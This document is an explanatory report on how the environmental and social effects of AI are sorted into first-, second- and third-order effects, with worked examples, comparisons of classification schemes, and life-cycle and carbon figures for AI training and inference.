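# First-, second- and third-order effects of AI on sustainability

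## What the three orders mean and where the division comes from

The data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI) use electricity and water, and making their chips takes metals, chemicals and a lot of energy. Companies use AI to control heating in buildings, plan delivery routes or look for oil, which changes how much fuel and material those activities use. Over time, cheaper and faster services may also change what people buy and which industries grow.

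Researchers commonly sort these effects into three orders. A first-order effect comes from making, running and discarding the hardware and infrastructure that AI needs. A second-order effect is a change, good or bad, in an activity's impact that comes from using AI in it. A third-order effect is a longer-term change in behaviour, consumption or economic structure that follows from AI being available. First-order effects are also called "direct", second-order effects "indirect", "application" or "enabling", and third-order effects "systemic" or "structural".

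The order describes how far removed an effect is from the AI system itself, so a third-order effect can be much larger than a first-order one. Most of the research covers environmental effects, especially energy use and carbon emissions, but the same division can also apply to social effects. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of published studies, includes the concentration of wealth and power among the systemic effects.

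### An office building where AI controls the heating

An AI system might run the heating in an office building. Sensors record the temperature of each room and whether anyone is in it. A model trained on past readings combines the current ones with the weather forecast, predicts how much heat each floor will need, and sets the boiler and radiators accordingly.

The first-order effects begin before anyone switches the system on. Miners extract the ore for the sensors, thermostats, network equipment and servers. Factories turn it into devices, which ships and lorries deliver. Once installed, the sensors use electricity day and night, and the servers also use electricity to train and run the model. Eventually somebody has to recycle or dump the equipment. Servers usually do other work as well, so only a share of their impact is attributable to the building.

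The system's intended benefit is a second-order effect. It stops heating empty rooms, so the boiler burns less fuel than it otherwise would. Second-order effects can also be harmful, as when a badly adjusted system overheats the top floor all winter. *Expected Environmental Impacts of Pervasive Computing* (Köhler and Erdmann, 2004) studied small networked processors embedded in everyday objects. It warned that complex heating controls need careful planning, calibration and maintenance, and that their complexity makes faults harder to find.

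Third-order effects start when people adjust their behaviour. When a smart building makes heating cheaper, occupants may raise the temperature for comfort or spend the savings on something else, such as plane tickets. *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues, 2021) gives both examples. Researchers call this a rebound effect. Efficiency makes something cheaper, faster or easier, so people use more of it or of something else, and part of the expected saving disappears.

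Such systems could cause wider changes if they become common. Köhler and Erdmann considered insulation and other passive measures the better option for new buildings, and worried that people who overrate electronic controls would neglect these measures. An assessor would struggle to detect any of these effects from the gas meter, which combines the fuel saved and the fuel burned for extra comfort in one figure.

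### Where the division comes from

The scheme grew out of research on information and communication technology (ICT), the field that covers computers, phones and the networks between them. At the turn of the century, optimists expected an almost "weightless" economy in which value came from information and needed few materials. Pessimists expected ICT to speed up consumption. Hertin and Berkhout (2002), two researchers at the University of Sussex, thought the evidence pointed to something messier. In a short article in the German journal *Ökologisches Wirtschaften* they separated direct, indirect and structural or behavioural effects, with examples of benefit and harm for each:

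| Effect of ICT | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Environmental monitoring, such as remote sensing | Impacts of production, use and disposal, such as electronic waste |
| Indirect | Better efficiency and fewer physical goods, such as intelligent logistics or electronic directories | More devices and incomplete replacement, such as online shopping on top of private shopping trips |
| Structural and behavioural | Changes in the economy and in lifestyles, such as the growth of "light" industries or green consumerism | More economic growth and material use, such as more long-distance travel |

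The table's cell for direct benefits is outdated. Hilty and Aebischer's (2015) version, in *ICT for Sustainability*, leaves it empty by definition, because direct effects are the environmental burden of providing the service. Satellite monitoring helps the environment only when somebody uses the information, so by that reasoning it belongs in the second row.

The division is slightly older than the 2002 article. Hilty and Aebischer trace it to a report that Berkhout and Hertin wrote for the OECD in 2001. Hilty and Lohmann (2013), in *An Annotated Bibliography of Conceptual Frameworks in ICT for Sustainability*, also mention a related typology from 1989, by Patricia Mokhtarian, of the ways telecommunications can replace trips or prompt new ones. Berkhout and Hertin (2004) published the full version of their argument in the journal *Futures* as *De-materialising and re-materialising*, which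 called for moving beyond the debate between optimists and pessimists.

Hertin and Berkhout argued in 2002 that direct effects were small compared with indirect and structural ones. They were writing about personal computers, mobile phones and television set-top boxes, and they relied on a brief survey of the literature. They offered no calculation comparing the three kinds of effect and complained that reliable data were missing. Their judgement may or may not hold for AI, but it is not a finding about AI, since today's AI data centres did not exist then. The 2004 paper adds that ICT reaches into so much economic activity that its environmental effects are hard to trace and measure, which is still a problem. The effects the two researchers thought largest were therefore also the ones they could measure least.

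A European Commission project on ICT and the environment up to 2020 used the numbered version. An alternative scheme split the effects of ICT into economic growth, shifts between sectors and better technology. Erdmann and Behrendt (2003) explain in *The future impact of ICT on environmental sustainability*, an interim report from the project, that the researchers preferred the three orders because the data and evidence for the alternative were poor.

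Hilty, Arnfalk and colleagues (2006) condensed the project into an article, *The relevance of information and communication technologies for environmental sustainability*, and built a simulation around the three orders. They define first-order effects as those of "the physical existence of ICT", from production to disposal. Second-order effects arise because ICT can change processes such as manufacturing or transport, which increases or reduces their environmental impact. Third-order effects arise as behaviour or economic structures adapt, over the medium or long term, to the "stable availability" of ICT and its services.

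The word "stable" matters there. A three-month trial of the heating system could show second-order effects but probably not third-order ones, because tenants are unlikely to change their habits, or developers their building plans, for a system that may soon be removed.

Hilty and colleagues credited the three types to Köhler and Erdmann and to a 2002 publication of the European Information Technology Observatory (EITO). Köhler and Erdmann had themselves credited EITO and several others, so the references in later papers lead back to different origins. The definitions also differ slightly. Köhler and Erdmann came close to equating the third order with rebound. Hilty and colleagues also included a shift from buying products to using services, which can save materials, so a third-order effect by their definition may be beneficial.

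### From ICT to AI

Because AI runs on ICT, applying the three orders to AI needed little argument. Ligozat and colleagues did so explicitly in 2021, when most studies of AI's footprint looked only at the energy computers use while running. They asked how to check the benefits of AI that its developers present as a solution to environmental problems. They distinguished the "AI service", which is all the digital equipment involved, from the "AI solution", which is the complete application, such as a smart building. First-order effects come from the service, but an assessor has to look at the whole solution to find second-order effects.

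They also explained why AI can have a larger environmental footprint than other software. It usually needs physical equipment to collect, move, store and process large amounts of data, and training deep neural networks also takes a lot of computation. The amount of data and the number of devices depend on the application. A surveillance satellite sends back a lot of data from very few devices, whereas a smart building produces less data but needs a sensor in every room.

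Later work has mostly kept the division and changed the labels. The 2026 review of effects on the environment and well-being follows a framework that Kaack and co-authors published in 2022 for greenhouse gas emissions. It classifies studies of effects beyond the hardware as "application-level" or "systemic". *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) uses three "channels": the direct footprint of computing, the effects that applications enable, and system-level changes in prices, behaviour, production and institutions.

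*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numbered orders and uses them to point out a gap in the debate. Some people study the footprint of AI systems and others promote AI for climate modelling or forest monitoring, but few ask what most applications do. An oil company can use AI to cut its extraction costs as readily as a manufacturer can use it to cut waste. The additional emissions that an application makes possible in this way are called enabled emissions, and they are second-order effects, like the fuel that the office building saves. For the third order, Kunkel and colleagues cite the history of computing, in which chips and data centres became more efficient, costs fell and computing expanded. They also cite targeted advertising, which raises consumption.

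### How an assessor approaches each order

The division is useful in practice because the orders call for different methods. The standard method for first-order effects is life cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials through manufacture, transport and use to disposal. The analyst first fixes a functional unit, a defined service to which all the impacts refer. For the smart building, Ligozat and colleagues suggest heating one square metre to 20°C for one year. The analyst then compiles an inventory of every process the service depends on, including the materials and energy each process uses and the emissions and waste it produces. If a server also handles work for other customers, the analyst assigns the building a share of the server's impact, for instance based on running time.

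The total counts greenhouse gases in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that compares gases by their warming effect. Over a hundred years, a tonne of methane warms the climate nearly thirty times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so it counts as nearly thirty tonnes of CO2e. The total for an office with a gas boiler should therefore include methane that leaks from the supply pipes as well as the boiler's exhaust.

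CO2e measures only climate impact, so an assessment has to report water use, toxic pollution and metal depletion separately. Ligozat and colleagues sensibly add that it must at least cover whatever the AI is supposed to improve. For a system that monitors biodiversity, that means assessing effects on biodiversity as well as carbon.

Measuring second-order effects requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe the baseline, because a building cannot spend the same winter both with and without an AI heating controller. Last year's gas bill is an unreliable substitute, since last winter may have been colder or a whole floor may have stood empty. The result depends just as much on the alternative chosen for comparison. An AI controller may look excellent compared with an old manual thermostat, but much less so compared with an ordinary programmable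 timer or the insulation that the owner could have bought with the same money. Ligozat and colleagues compare two life cycle assessments, one of the building with AI, including all the AI equipment, and one of the building without it. The accuracy of this comparison still depends on the estimate for the building without AI.

They put third-order effects outside their method. It holds everything else constant while AI improves or replaces an existing application, so it leaves out changes such as tenants turning up the heating. In 2015, Hilty and Aebischer found an established methodology only for first-order effects.

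Estimates tend to become less certain from the first order to the third. An assessor can, at least in principle, meter a server or visit the factory that made it, but the existing first-order figures are not necessarily reliable. Köhler and Erdmann thought the life cycle studies of electronics available in 2004 so uncertain that they used them only to identify priorities for precaution, and Ligozat and colleagues found very little information on the manufacture of graphics processing units, the chips that do much of the computing in AI. Estimates of second-order effects are also uncertain because the baseline is uncertain. For third-order effects, the assessor must also guess how people and markets will react, sometimes years ahead.

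Köhler and Erdmann concluded that they could not reliably predict the second- and third-order effects of embedded processors. Instead, they reasoned from the effects of earlier ICT, expecting the new devices to intensify or speed up those effects. Anyone who does the same for AI is assuming that AI will resemble earlier ICT, and should say so.

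## Deciding which order an effect belongs to

After listing what an AI system changes, an assessor assigns each item an order. This is easier if each item describes a concrete change, such as "the boiler burns less gas". An item like "the impact of smart buildings" can't be given a single order because it covers several effects.

Three questions settle most cases. The assessor takes them in order and stops at the first yes.

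1. Does the effect come from making, powering, cooling or discarding the physical equipment? Then it is first-order, like the electricity that the heating system's servers use.
2. Does it come from a change in the activity where somebody applies AI? Then it is second-order, like the fuel saved by not heating empty rooms.
3. Does it come from people, markets or institutions adapting to what AI has made possible? Then it is third-order, like the fuel burned because occupants now prefer a warmer office.

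An effect's order depends on its cause, so one boiler can show a second-order and a third-order effect in the same week. Timing is a weaker guide, because a badly adjusted controller can waste fuel for ten years and the waste is still a second-order effect.

### The main schemes side by side

Most published schemes fit these questions, but they draw the lines between orders in different places. The OECD's draft chapter *Greener and Smarter* (2010) distinguishes direct, enabling and systemic impacts, which correspond to the first, second and third orders. Kaack and co-authors (2022) distinguish computing-related, application-level and systemic impacts, which correspond to the same three orders.

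*Artificial Intelligence and the twin transition* (Bohnsack, Pinkse and Reischauer, 2026) classifies effects in relation to the firm that adopts AI. "Direct" effects appear soon after adoption, within the firm's existing activities, and include both the resources that AI saves and the footprint of the computing. "Indirect" effects build up later, as behaviour, prices and hardware cycles adjust. They may be harmful (rebound) or helpful ("prebound", where the savings exceed the forecast). "Generative" effects come from activities that were not feasible without AI, and are called "unlocking" if green and "path-escalating" if harmful.

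| Scheme | From the equipment | From the activity where AI is applied | From later adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilty and Aebischer (2015) | Direct effects, all harmful | Enabling effects: optimisation, substitution, induction, obsolescence | Systemic effects: rebound, new risks, more sustainable patterns of consumption |
| OECD (2010) | Direct impacts, helpful or harmful | Enabling impacts: optimisation, substitution, induction, degradation | Systemic impacts: better information, dynamic pricing, technology adoption, rebound |
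| Kaack and co-authors (2022) | Computing-related impacts | Application-level impacts | Systemic impacts |
| Kunkel and colleagues (2026) | AI as object: "sustainability of AI" | AI as application: "AI for sustainability" if helpful, "AI against sustainability" if harmful | Also AI as application; the example is rebound, under "AI against sustainability" |
| Bohnsack and colleagues (2026) | Footprint effects (direct) | Efficiency effects (direct); unlocking and path-escalating effects (generative) | Prebound and rebound effects (indirect) |

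"Direct" is the most confusing term here. In four of the schemes, the saved heating fuel is an enabling or application effect, but Bohnsack and colleagues count it as direct. A company that reports the "direct effect" of its AI may therefore mean the servers' environmental burden, the saving, or the difference between them.

The OECD chapter also separates second- and third-order effects differently. It counts smart meters that inform households, and electricity prices that change with supply, as systemic impacts because they work through people's behaviour. By the three questions above, a household running its washing machine when an AI system signals cheap power is a second-order effect, because the system is meant to shift demand. If cheap power later leads the household to buy a tumble dryer, that is a third-order effect.

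### Rebound

Most schemes place rebound in the third order because it depends on how people and markets respond. It is easy to confuse with induction, in which a technology increases the use of another resource. Hilty and Aebischer's example is a printer, which uses paper faster than a typewriter. They treat induction as a second-order effect because it concerns one resource in one firm or household. They describe rebound as the combined result of many processes that interact across the economy.

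Some assessors nevertheless measure rebound in the same calculation as the application. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes standards for these assessments. According to the network equipment maker Ericsson, the older standard, L.1410, gives guidance only on first- and second-order effects. The newer L.1480, *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), also covers "higher order effects such as rebound". According to an ITU presentation, the method has three tiers of assessment, and assessors estimate higher-order effects only in the most thorough one. In the other two, they may identify these effects but don't estimate them.

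The French telecoms company Orange did a similarly thorough study of teleworking at one of its sites. It compared 2022, when 80% of employees teleworked two days a week, with 2020, when 35% teleworked one and a half days a week. According to figures the ITU presented, the reduction in travel saved 182.9 tonnes of CO2e, while videoconferencing added 2.1 tonnes, remaining commutes and new daily trips added 55.9, and home heating added 13.9. This left a saving of 111 tonnes. An assessor could set out the effects of an AI application in the same way.

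The new trips are a reaction to teleworking, so they are a third-order effect, even though they are counted in the same sum as the second-order saving. Anyone who reports this total should say that it already includes the new trips, or someone may deduct them again when adding up the three orders.

*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) also divides rebound effects into three orders. It uses "first order" for people consuming more of the improved service, "second order" for people spending the saved money or time on something else, and "third order" for adjustments across the whole economy. All three are third-order effects of AI as this report uses the term.

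### Cheaper computing, gas plants and oil

When computing becomes cheaper and people use more AI as a result, servers use more electricity, so this is a first-order effect by the first question. But the extra use is a response to lower costs, so Kunkel and colleagues count it as a third-order effect and Bohnsack and colleagues call it a "scale rebound".

When a more efficient chip leads to more use of AI, the label for the extra electricity depends on the purpose. In a total for AI's footprint, it belongs in the first order and must be counted only there. In an estimate of how much the chip saves, it is a rebound effect to subtract from the expected saving. The OECD likewise wrote in 2010 that the rising efficiency of semiconductors must be weighed against the growing use of ICT products.

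Use can grow for reasons other than rebound. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reproduces figures showing that data-centre workloads rose by 340% between 2015 and 2022, while data-centre energy use, excluding cryptocurrency, rose by 20–70%. Efficiency evidently held energy use down. But the number of internet users also grew by 78% in those years, so the figures don't show how many of the additional workloads exist because computing became cheaper.

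When a company builds a gas plant to power a data centre, most of the plant's emissions are first-order effects. Hilty and Aebischer include the supply of electricity and the power for cooling in the life cycle of the equipment. If the plant also serves a nearby town, only the data centre's share of the emissions counts. Third-order effects begin when others adapt to the plant. For example, the grid operator may postpone a wind farm because the gas plant has spare capacity, or the plant may keep running for decades after the data centre has closed.

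The emissions that AI enables in the oil industry are harder to classify. They are second-order, but Bohnsack and colleagues call AI-supported exploration path-escalating when it opens up reserves that firms could not reach before. The researchers distinguish this from rebound because no efficiency saving has been lost. These emissions can be both second-order and path-escalating, because the AI still changes the activity in which the company uses it.

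Kunkel and colleagues also warn that lower extraction costs can raise demand for oil and gas and slow the move away from them. This third-order effect overlaps with the second-order estimate. If an AI system helps a company extract a million more barrels, the simplest second-order estimate counts the emissions from all of them. Some of those barrels will replace oil from other producers, and the rest will add to consumption because the price has fallen. Adding the rise in consumption to the million barrels would therefore count some of the oil twice.

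### "First-order" does not mean most important

An effect's order does not indicate its size and is a poor guide to how much attention it deserves. This differs from everyday English, where a first-order problem is a major one, and from mathematics, where the first-order term is usually the main part of an approximation. The 2026 review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* found that only 11% of environmental studies consider systemic effects, and it warns that these could outweigh the effects of individual applications.

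### The orders are not Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Many companies report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which also has three numbered categories. The World Bank and ITU's *Measuring the Emissions & Energy Footprint of the ICT Sector* (2024) describes them. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, including those of its suppliers and customers.

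Unlike the scopes, which sort emissions by their relation to one company, the orders sort effects by their relation to AI. The ITU's overview standard L.1400 covers scopes and orders in separate clauses.

If a haulage company installs an AI route planner and its own diesel lorries burn less fuel as a result, the saving is a second-order effect. Hilty and Aebischer would call it optimisation, the OECD an enabling impact, Kaack and co-authors an application-level impact, Kunkel and colleagues "AI for sustainability", and Bohnsack and colleagues a direct efficiency effect. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, it appears as a fall in the company's Scope 1 emissions.

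Other companies would account for the emissions from the same diesel differently. A retailer that hires the haulier counts its share of them in Scope 3. The firm that sold the planner burned none of the fuel, so the saving does not reduce its own emissions. It may instead claim avoided emissions, which are the emissions it estimates the planner has prevented relative to a baseline. The consultancy Carbone 4 gives IT companies guidance on reporting such claims in a separate pillar of its dashboard.

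The electricity that runs the planner is a first-order effect wherever the computing happens, but the scope of its emissions depends on who owns the servers and the power source. The haulier would report the emissions under Scope 2 if it runs the servers in its own office on grid power, under Scope 3 if it rents servers from a cloud provider, and under Scope 1 if it powers its own servers with its own generator.

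Kunkel and colleagues want the law to bring emissions scopes closer to the orders of effects. They propose stricter reporting of Scope 3 emissions that arise after a company's own activities, so that AI companies would have to account for what their customers do with their systems. An AI company that supplies the oil industry would then report some second-order effects in Scope 3, but that scope would still include the manufacture of the chips it buys, which is a first-order effect.

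### Criticisms of the three orders

Hilty and Aebischer criticised their own matrix in the chapter that presents it, writing that it "mixes up levels of abstraction and categories of effects". Its second level describes individual actions, such as a household replacing printed books with an e-book reader, while its third describes the whole economy. Because the actions affect one another through markets, nobody can work out the total from the individual actions alone. Strictly speaking, rebound is then the relationship between what the individual actions appear to save and what the whole economy saves, rather than an additional third-level effect. The double-counted oil above is a practical result of this problem.

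They also objected to deciding in advance which effects are good. An e-book reader helps only if it prevents enough books from being printed, and some induced consumption may do no harm. Sustainable development concerns the whole planet, so in their view nobody can call an isolated action part of the solution without a procedure for working out its wider consequences.

The LES model divides effects into life-cycle, enabling and structural impacts. It drops the labels "problem" and "solution" and describes every enabling impact as the replacement of one resource by another. Using information to save fuel, for example, is process optimisation, and sending invoices by email instead of post is media substitution. When a heating system takes its instructions over the internet, its owner has replaced internal information with external information. That may save energy or allow remote maintenance,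 but it also exposes the system to misuse. Structural impacts are lasting changes visible in the economy as a whole or in institutions such as laws and social norms.

LES deals well with the objection about labels. It is less help with the other objection, because it doesn't give assessors a way to get from individual replacements to an economy-wide total. Rottenberg and colleagues returned to the older matrix for their 2026 account of AI. They acknowledged the criticism but valued the matrix because it makes readers consider harm as well as benefit, and the long term as well as the short term.

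In the 2026 review, 92% of the environmental studies of AI applications gave a mostly positive picture, compared with 53% of the studies of systemic effects. The reviewers suspect that researchers often study applications designed to help the environment and leave out the rest. A reasonable compromise is to keep the matrix but not label an effect positive or negative until there is evidence.

Another weakness is that numbering the orders suggests a one-way chain, although third-order growth in AI use leads to more data centres, whose footprint is first-order. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, uses three levels that allow for such feedback. These are the economic, political and technical conditions that shape AI, the mechanisms that spread harm, and the resulting impacts. The levels suit a study of how damage builds up, but they cover only harms, so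 they cannot replace the three orders in an assessment that also has to count savings.

Bohnsack and colleagues concede that their six effects overlap, compound and change over time, which makes them hard to separate in practice. They offer the typology as a basis for the strategic questions firms should ask when they adopt AI, not as a precise measurement tool. That is reasonable for a manager choosing between projects, but assessors who have to produce a total need stricter boundaries, and should record where they placed each doubtful effect and why.

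### Jobs, inequality and other social effects

The 2026 review also applied Kaack and co-authors' levels to 768 studies of human well-being. It classed 55% as dealing with applications and 44% with systemic effects. Only 1% dealt with the computing level, where the review places precarious data work, much of it in poorer countries, and the burdens of mines and data centres on people living nearby.

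To include such work, the first sorting question has to cover more than hardware. People who label training data or check a model's answers help make the AI system, so the effects on their pay and working conditions are first-order. Hilty and Aebischer partly allowed for this when they noted that a life cycle assessment may need to include the social impact of mining and informal recycling.

AI's effects on employment can be second-order or third-order. If a bank replaces its call centre staff with a chatbot, the lost jobs are a second-order effect, because they come from a change in the activity where the bank uses AI. The effects are third-order if the former staff then compete for other office work and push down wages there, or if young people stop training for such jobs. The chatbot might also save office space and electricity. An assessor would record those savings as a second-order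 environmental benefit beside the second-order social harm, since there is no common unit for subtracting one from the other.

Inequality can be a first-, second- or third-order effect, so the topic alone does not determine the order. Low pay for data workers is first-order, discrimination by an AI system that screens job applicants is second-order, and a long-term shift of income from workers to the owners of capital is third-order. The evidence is also thinner than for energy. In the review, 54% of the well-being studies were classed as conceptual, meaning that they rely on reasoning about effects rather than measurement.

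Research on AI risk often counts orders differently from sustainability research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives mass unemployment through automation as an example of a first-order effect and the political instability that follows as second-order. It starts counting at the initial harm, whereas sustainability research starts at the equipment. In the terms used here, the automation of a particular job would be second-order and the political instability third-order, so anyone who combines the two literatures has to relabel one of them.

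## Measuring the first-order effects of building and running AI

### Setting up the assessment

Measuring first-order effects starts with choosing the functional unit. This might be one answered question for a chatbot, one complete training run for a developer, or a year of staff use for a company that buys AI services. A figure per question needs particular care, because it can fall every year while growth in the number of questions raises total emissions.

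*More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) compares two very different models using one unit: the complete training of a model of a given size, for a given number of hours on one type of graphics processing unit (GPU), in a given place and year. The unit includes place and year because one model was trained in France, where electricity is mostly nuclear and causes far lower emissions than in Iowa, where the other was trained.

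The next step is to list the equipment. Ligozat and colleagues sort it into user devices, networks and data centres. For the office building's heating system, the list includes the thermostats, network equipment, servers and the developers' own computers. Cooling and power supplies count too. The ITU standard they follow requires assessors to count some items, such as the manufacture of support equipment, but only recommends counting others, such as the construction of the site. Two assessments can therefore both follow the standard even if only one includes construction.

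An assessment needs figures for the production, use and disposal of each piece of equipment. The model has its own life cycle, which the French standards body AFNOR divides into seven phases: data, design, training, validation, deployment, use and end of life. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) uses these phases but covers only the main training stage and validation. Anyone may download and modify an open model, so no single assessment can cover all its uses.

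The final training run is only part of the development work. According to Rottenberg and colleagues, developers may train or retrain trial versions up to 5,000 times, usually on a sample of the data. They also cite a 2022 article in which Facebook's researchers put power use at 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). That split covered many kinds of AI, including recommendation systems, so an assessor shouldn't apply it to a chatbot without evidence.

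*Green AI* (2025), a review of 43 contributions, found that they concentrate on training and inference and almost entirely omit chip fabrication, ocean shipping, recycling and landfill. Disposal is especially hard to assess. Ligozat and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of the world's electrical and electronic waste escapes formal collection, and nobody has good data on what happens to it.

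The assessor then divides up the impacts of shared equipment. The thermostats serve only the building, so all their impacts belong to it. The assessor can reasonably divide a server's impacts by running time and a network's by the volume of data. If a data centre sells storage and computing from the same machines, Ligozat and colleagues suggest dividing the impacts by economic value.

A program's electricity use includes the extra power the server draws to run it and an equal share of the power the server draws just by being switched on. If four programs run at once, each is assigned a quarter of this baseline power. To account for idle time, Falk and colleagues spread all of a GPU's impacts over the hours in which it does useful work, so a GPU that is idle half the time has twice as much manufacturing impact per useful hour as one that is always in use.

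Finally, the assessor chooses the impact categories, and each one besides carbon has its own pitfalls. For water, withdrawal is all the water a data centre takes in, while consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because of evaporation. Rottenberg and colleagues cite estimates that data centres worldwide withdrew about 5,500 billion litres and consumed about 560 billion in 2023, so confusing the two gives an error of about a factor of ten. A litre also matters more where water is scarce, which a global total doesn't reflect.

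Studies usually measure mineral use in kilograms of antimony equivalent, weighting each material by its scarcity. Toxicity scores estimate the harm from substances that mines and factories release. Electronic waste is measured by weight, and studies should also report the share that recyclers handle.

### The carbon calculation

The carbon calculation has one term for running the equipment and one for making it:

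**emissions = (computing energy × overhead × grid intensity) + (embodied emissions × hours used ÷ lifetime hours)**

Computing energy is the power the equipment draws multiplied by the time it runs. Overhead, or power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power conversion take 0.2 kWh for every kWh of computing. Grid intensity is the amount of CO2e released per kWh of electricity. The second term is the job's share of the embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting and disposing of the equipment.

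Suppose a group of servers draws 10 kW for 1,000 hours (all numbers here are invented). The servers use 10,000 kWh, or 12,000 kWh after multiplying by an overhead factor of 1.2. If the grid emits 0.4 kg of CO2e per kWh, the operational emissions are 4.8 tonnes. If the hardware has 5 tonnes of embodied emissions and lasts 43,800 hours, which is five years of continuous running, the share for these 1,000 hours is 0.11 tonnes. The total is 4.9 tonnes, about 2% of it embodied.

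On a grid that emits only 0.02 kg per kWh, the same job causes 0.24 tonnes of operational emissions. Embodied emissions are still 0.11 tonnes, but they now make up about 32% of the total. Counting only electricity would therefore miss about a third of the emissions, compared with very little in the first case.

The embodied part also depends on how long the servers are assumed to last and how much they are used. If the owner replaces them after three years, it rises to 0.19 tonnes. If they also stand idle half the time, it rises to 0.38 tonnes, which is more than the electricity emissions on the cleaner grid. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) modelled a centre in Sweden, where electricity is low in carbon, and found that embodied emissions dominated, so keeping servers for longer reduced the total. Where electricity comes mainly from coal, replacing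 old servers with more efficient ones may be the better choice.

### Google, Mistral and a dismantled GPU

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses data that outsiders lack, power readings from the machines that answer users' questions. Google's researchers identified every model behind the company's Gemini assistant, measured the energy used by the machines assigned to each over a day or longer, and divided it by the number of prompts. They reported that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds.

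The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this. The processors and memory that support them used 0.06 Wh, and idle reserve machines and data-centre overhead used 0.02 Wh each. A narrower estimate, which imitates a typical benchmark by counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, is 0.10 Wh. Both the total and the narrower estimate exclude training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

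The carbon figure of 0.03 g of CO2e per prompt depends heavily on an accounting choice. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company can report its electricity emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where the company used the electricity, while the market-based method credits the company for the clean power it buys. Google used its market-based factor of 94 g per kWh. With its location-based factor of 345 g per kWh, the figure would be about 0.09 g, three times as much for the same electricity use.

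The water figure, 0.26 millilitres, covers cooling at the data centres. It leaves out the water that power stations and chip factories use.

To get their median of 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt, Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They explain that the median disregards a small number of prompts that use a disproportionate amount of energy. It is a fair description of a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts will probably underestimate Gemini's total energy use.

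The French developer Mistral drew a wider boundary in its life cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2, which it worked on with Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. The assessment includes hardware manufacture but not users' devices, and uses location-based emissions. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that one answer of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) causes 1.14 g of CO2e, consumes 45 millilitres of water and depletes minerals equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony.

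Mistral also gives totals for the model of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent. By the factor Mistral quotes, the antimony figure equals the resource depletion from extracting about 280 kg of gold. Mistral presents these totals as the footprint of training, but also describes them as the model's impacts "after 18 months of usage", so it isn't clear how much use they include.

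If the reported training emissions cover training alone, they equal the emissions from about 18 billion answers. A model that gives 18 billion answers before its developer retires it would then have a true footprint per answer of twice the published figure, and a model that gives only a few billion would have a much larger one. Mistral recommends that companies also calculate the share of life-cycle emissions that comes from inference, partly to check whether a model has been used enough to justify its training. It treats publishing that share as optional, which is unfortunate because buyers can't calculate it themselves.

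Falk and colleagues took apart an Nvidia A100, the GPU most widely used for training until late 2023, dissolved ground-up components in acid and measured which elements they contained. They then estimated 16 kinds of impact from training two models, BLOOM in France and GPT-4 in Iowa. Their estimates cover the GPU cards but not the rest of the server, the cooling or the building.

Training BLOOM, for example, took 1.08 million GPU hours at an assumed 400 watts, or 432,000 kWh. At 90 g of CO2e per kWh, that produced 38.9 tonnes. Each GPU also has embodied emissions of 141 kg, which add 5.8 tonnes when spread over three years of constant use, about 13% of the total. An earlier study by Luccioni and co-authors found 24.7 tonnes of operational emissions and 3.64 tonnes of embodied emissions. Their operational figure is lower mainly because they used a grid intensity of 57 g per kWh, and their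 embodied figure is lower mostly because they assumed a GPU lasts six years.

For GPT-4, running the cards caused about 97% of the climate impact, but making them caused about 94% of the cancer-related toxicity, 81% of the freshwater pollution by nutrients and 71% of the depletion of minerals and metals. Within manufacture, the chip and its memory caused most of the carbon emissions, while the heatsink, a block of nearly pure copper that cools the chip, caused 91% of the cancer-related toxicity. Switching a data centre to clean electricity therefore doesn't reduce most of the cancer-related toxicity.

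The carbon results are also more robust than those for toxicity and mineral depletion. When Falk and colleagues varied power use within realistic limits, the estimated climate impact rose or fell by about a quarter. Varying the cards' lifespan and utilisation raised the toxicity estimate to as much as three times the reference value. Replacing generic data with their own measurements raised the estimate of mineral depletion by 33% but changed the carbon estimates only modestly.

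| | Elsworth and colleagues | Mistral AI | Falk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | Median Gemini text prompt | 400-token answer; also totals for the model | Complete training of BLOOM or GPT-4 |
| Equipment | AI chips, supporting processors and memory, idle machines, overhead | Servers and cooling | GPU cards only |
| Manufacture | AI chips, processors and memory; carbon only | Yes | Yes, measured from a dismantled card |
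| Electricity emissions | Market-based | Location-based | Average for the local grid |
| Categories | Energy, carbon, water | Carbon, water, minerals | 16, including toxicity |

### Why figures per query differ

Mistral's carbon figure per answer is nearly forty times Google's, and its water figure is about 170 times as large. Using location-based accounting for Google's figure reduces the carbon gap to a factor of about twelve. The rest could come from Mistral's longer answers, less efficient model, less efficient machines or more complete data on manufacture. Mistral published no energy figure per answer, so outsiders cannot separate these causes. The published figures do not show that Google's AI is forty times cleaner than Mistral's.

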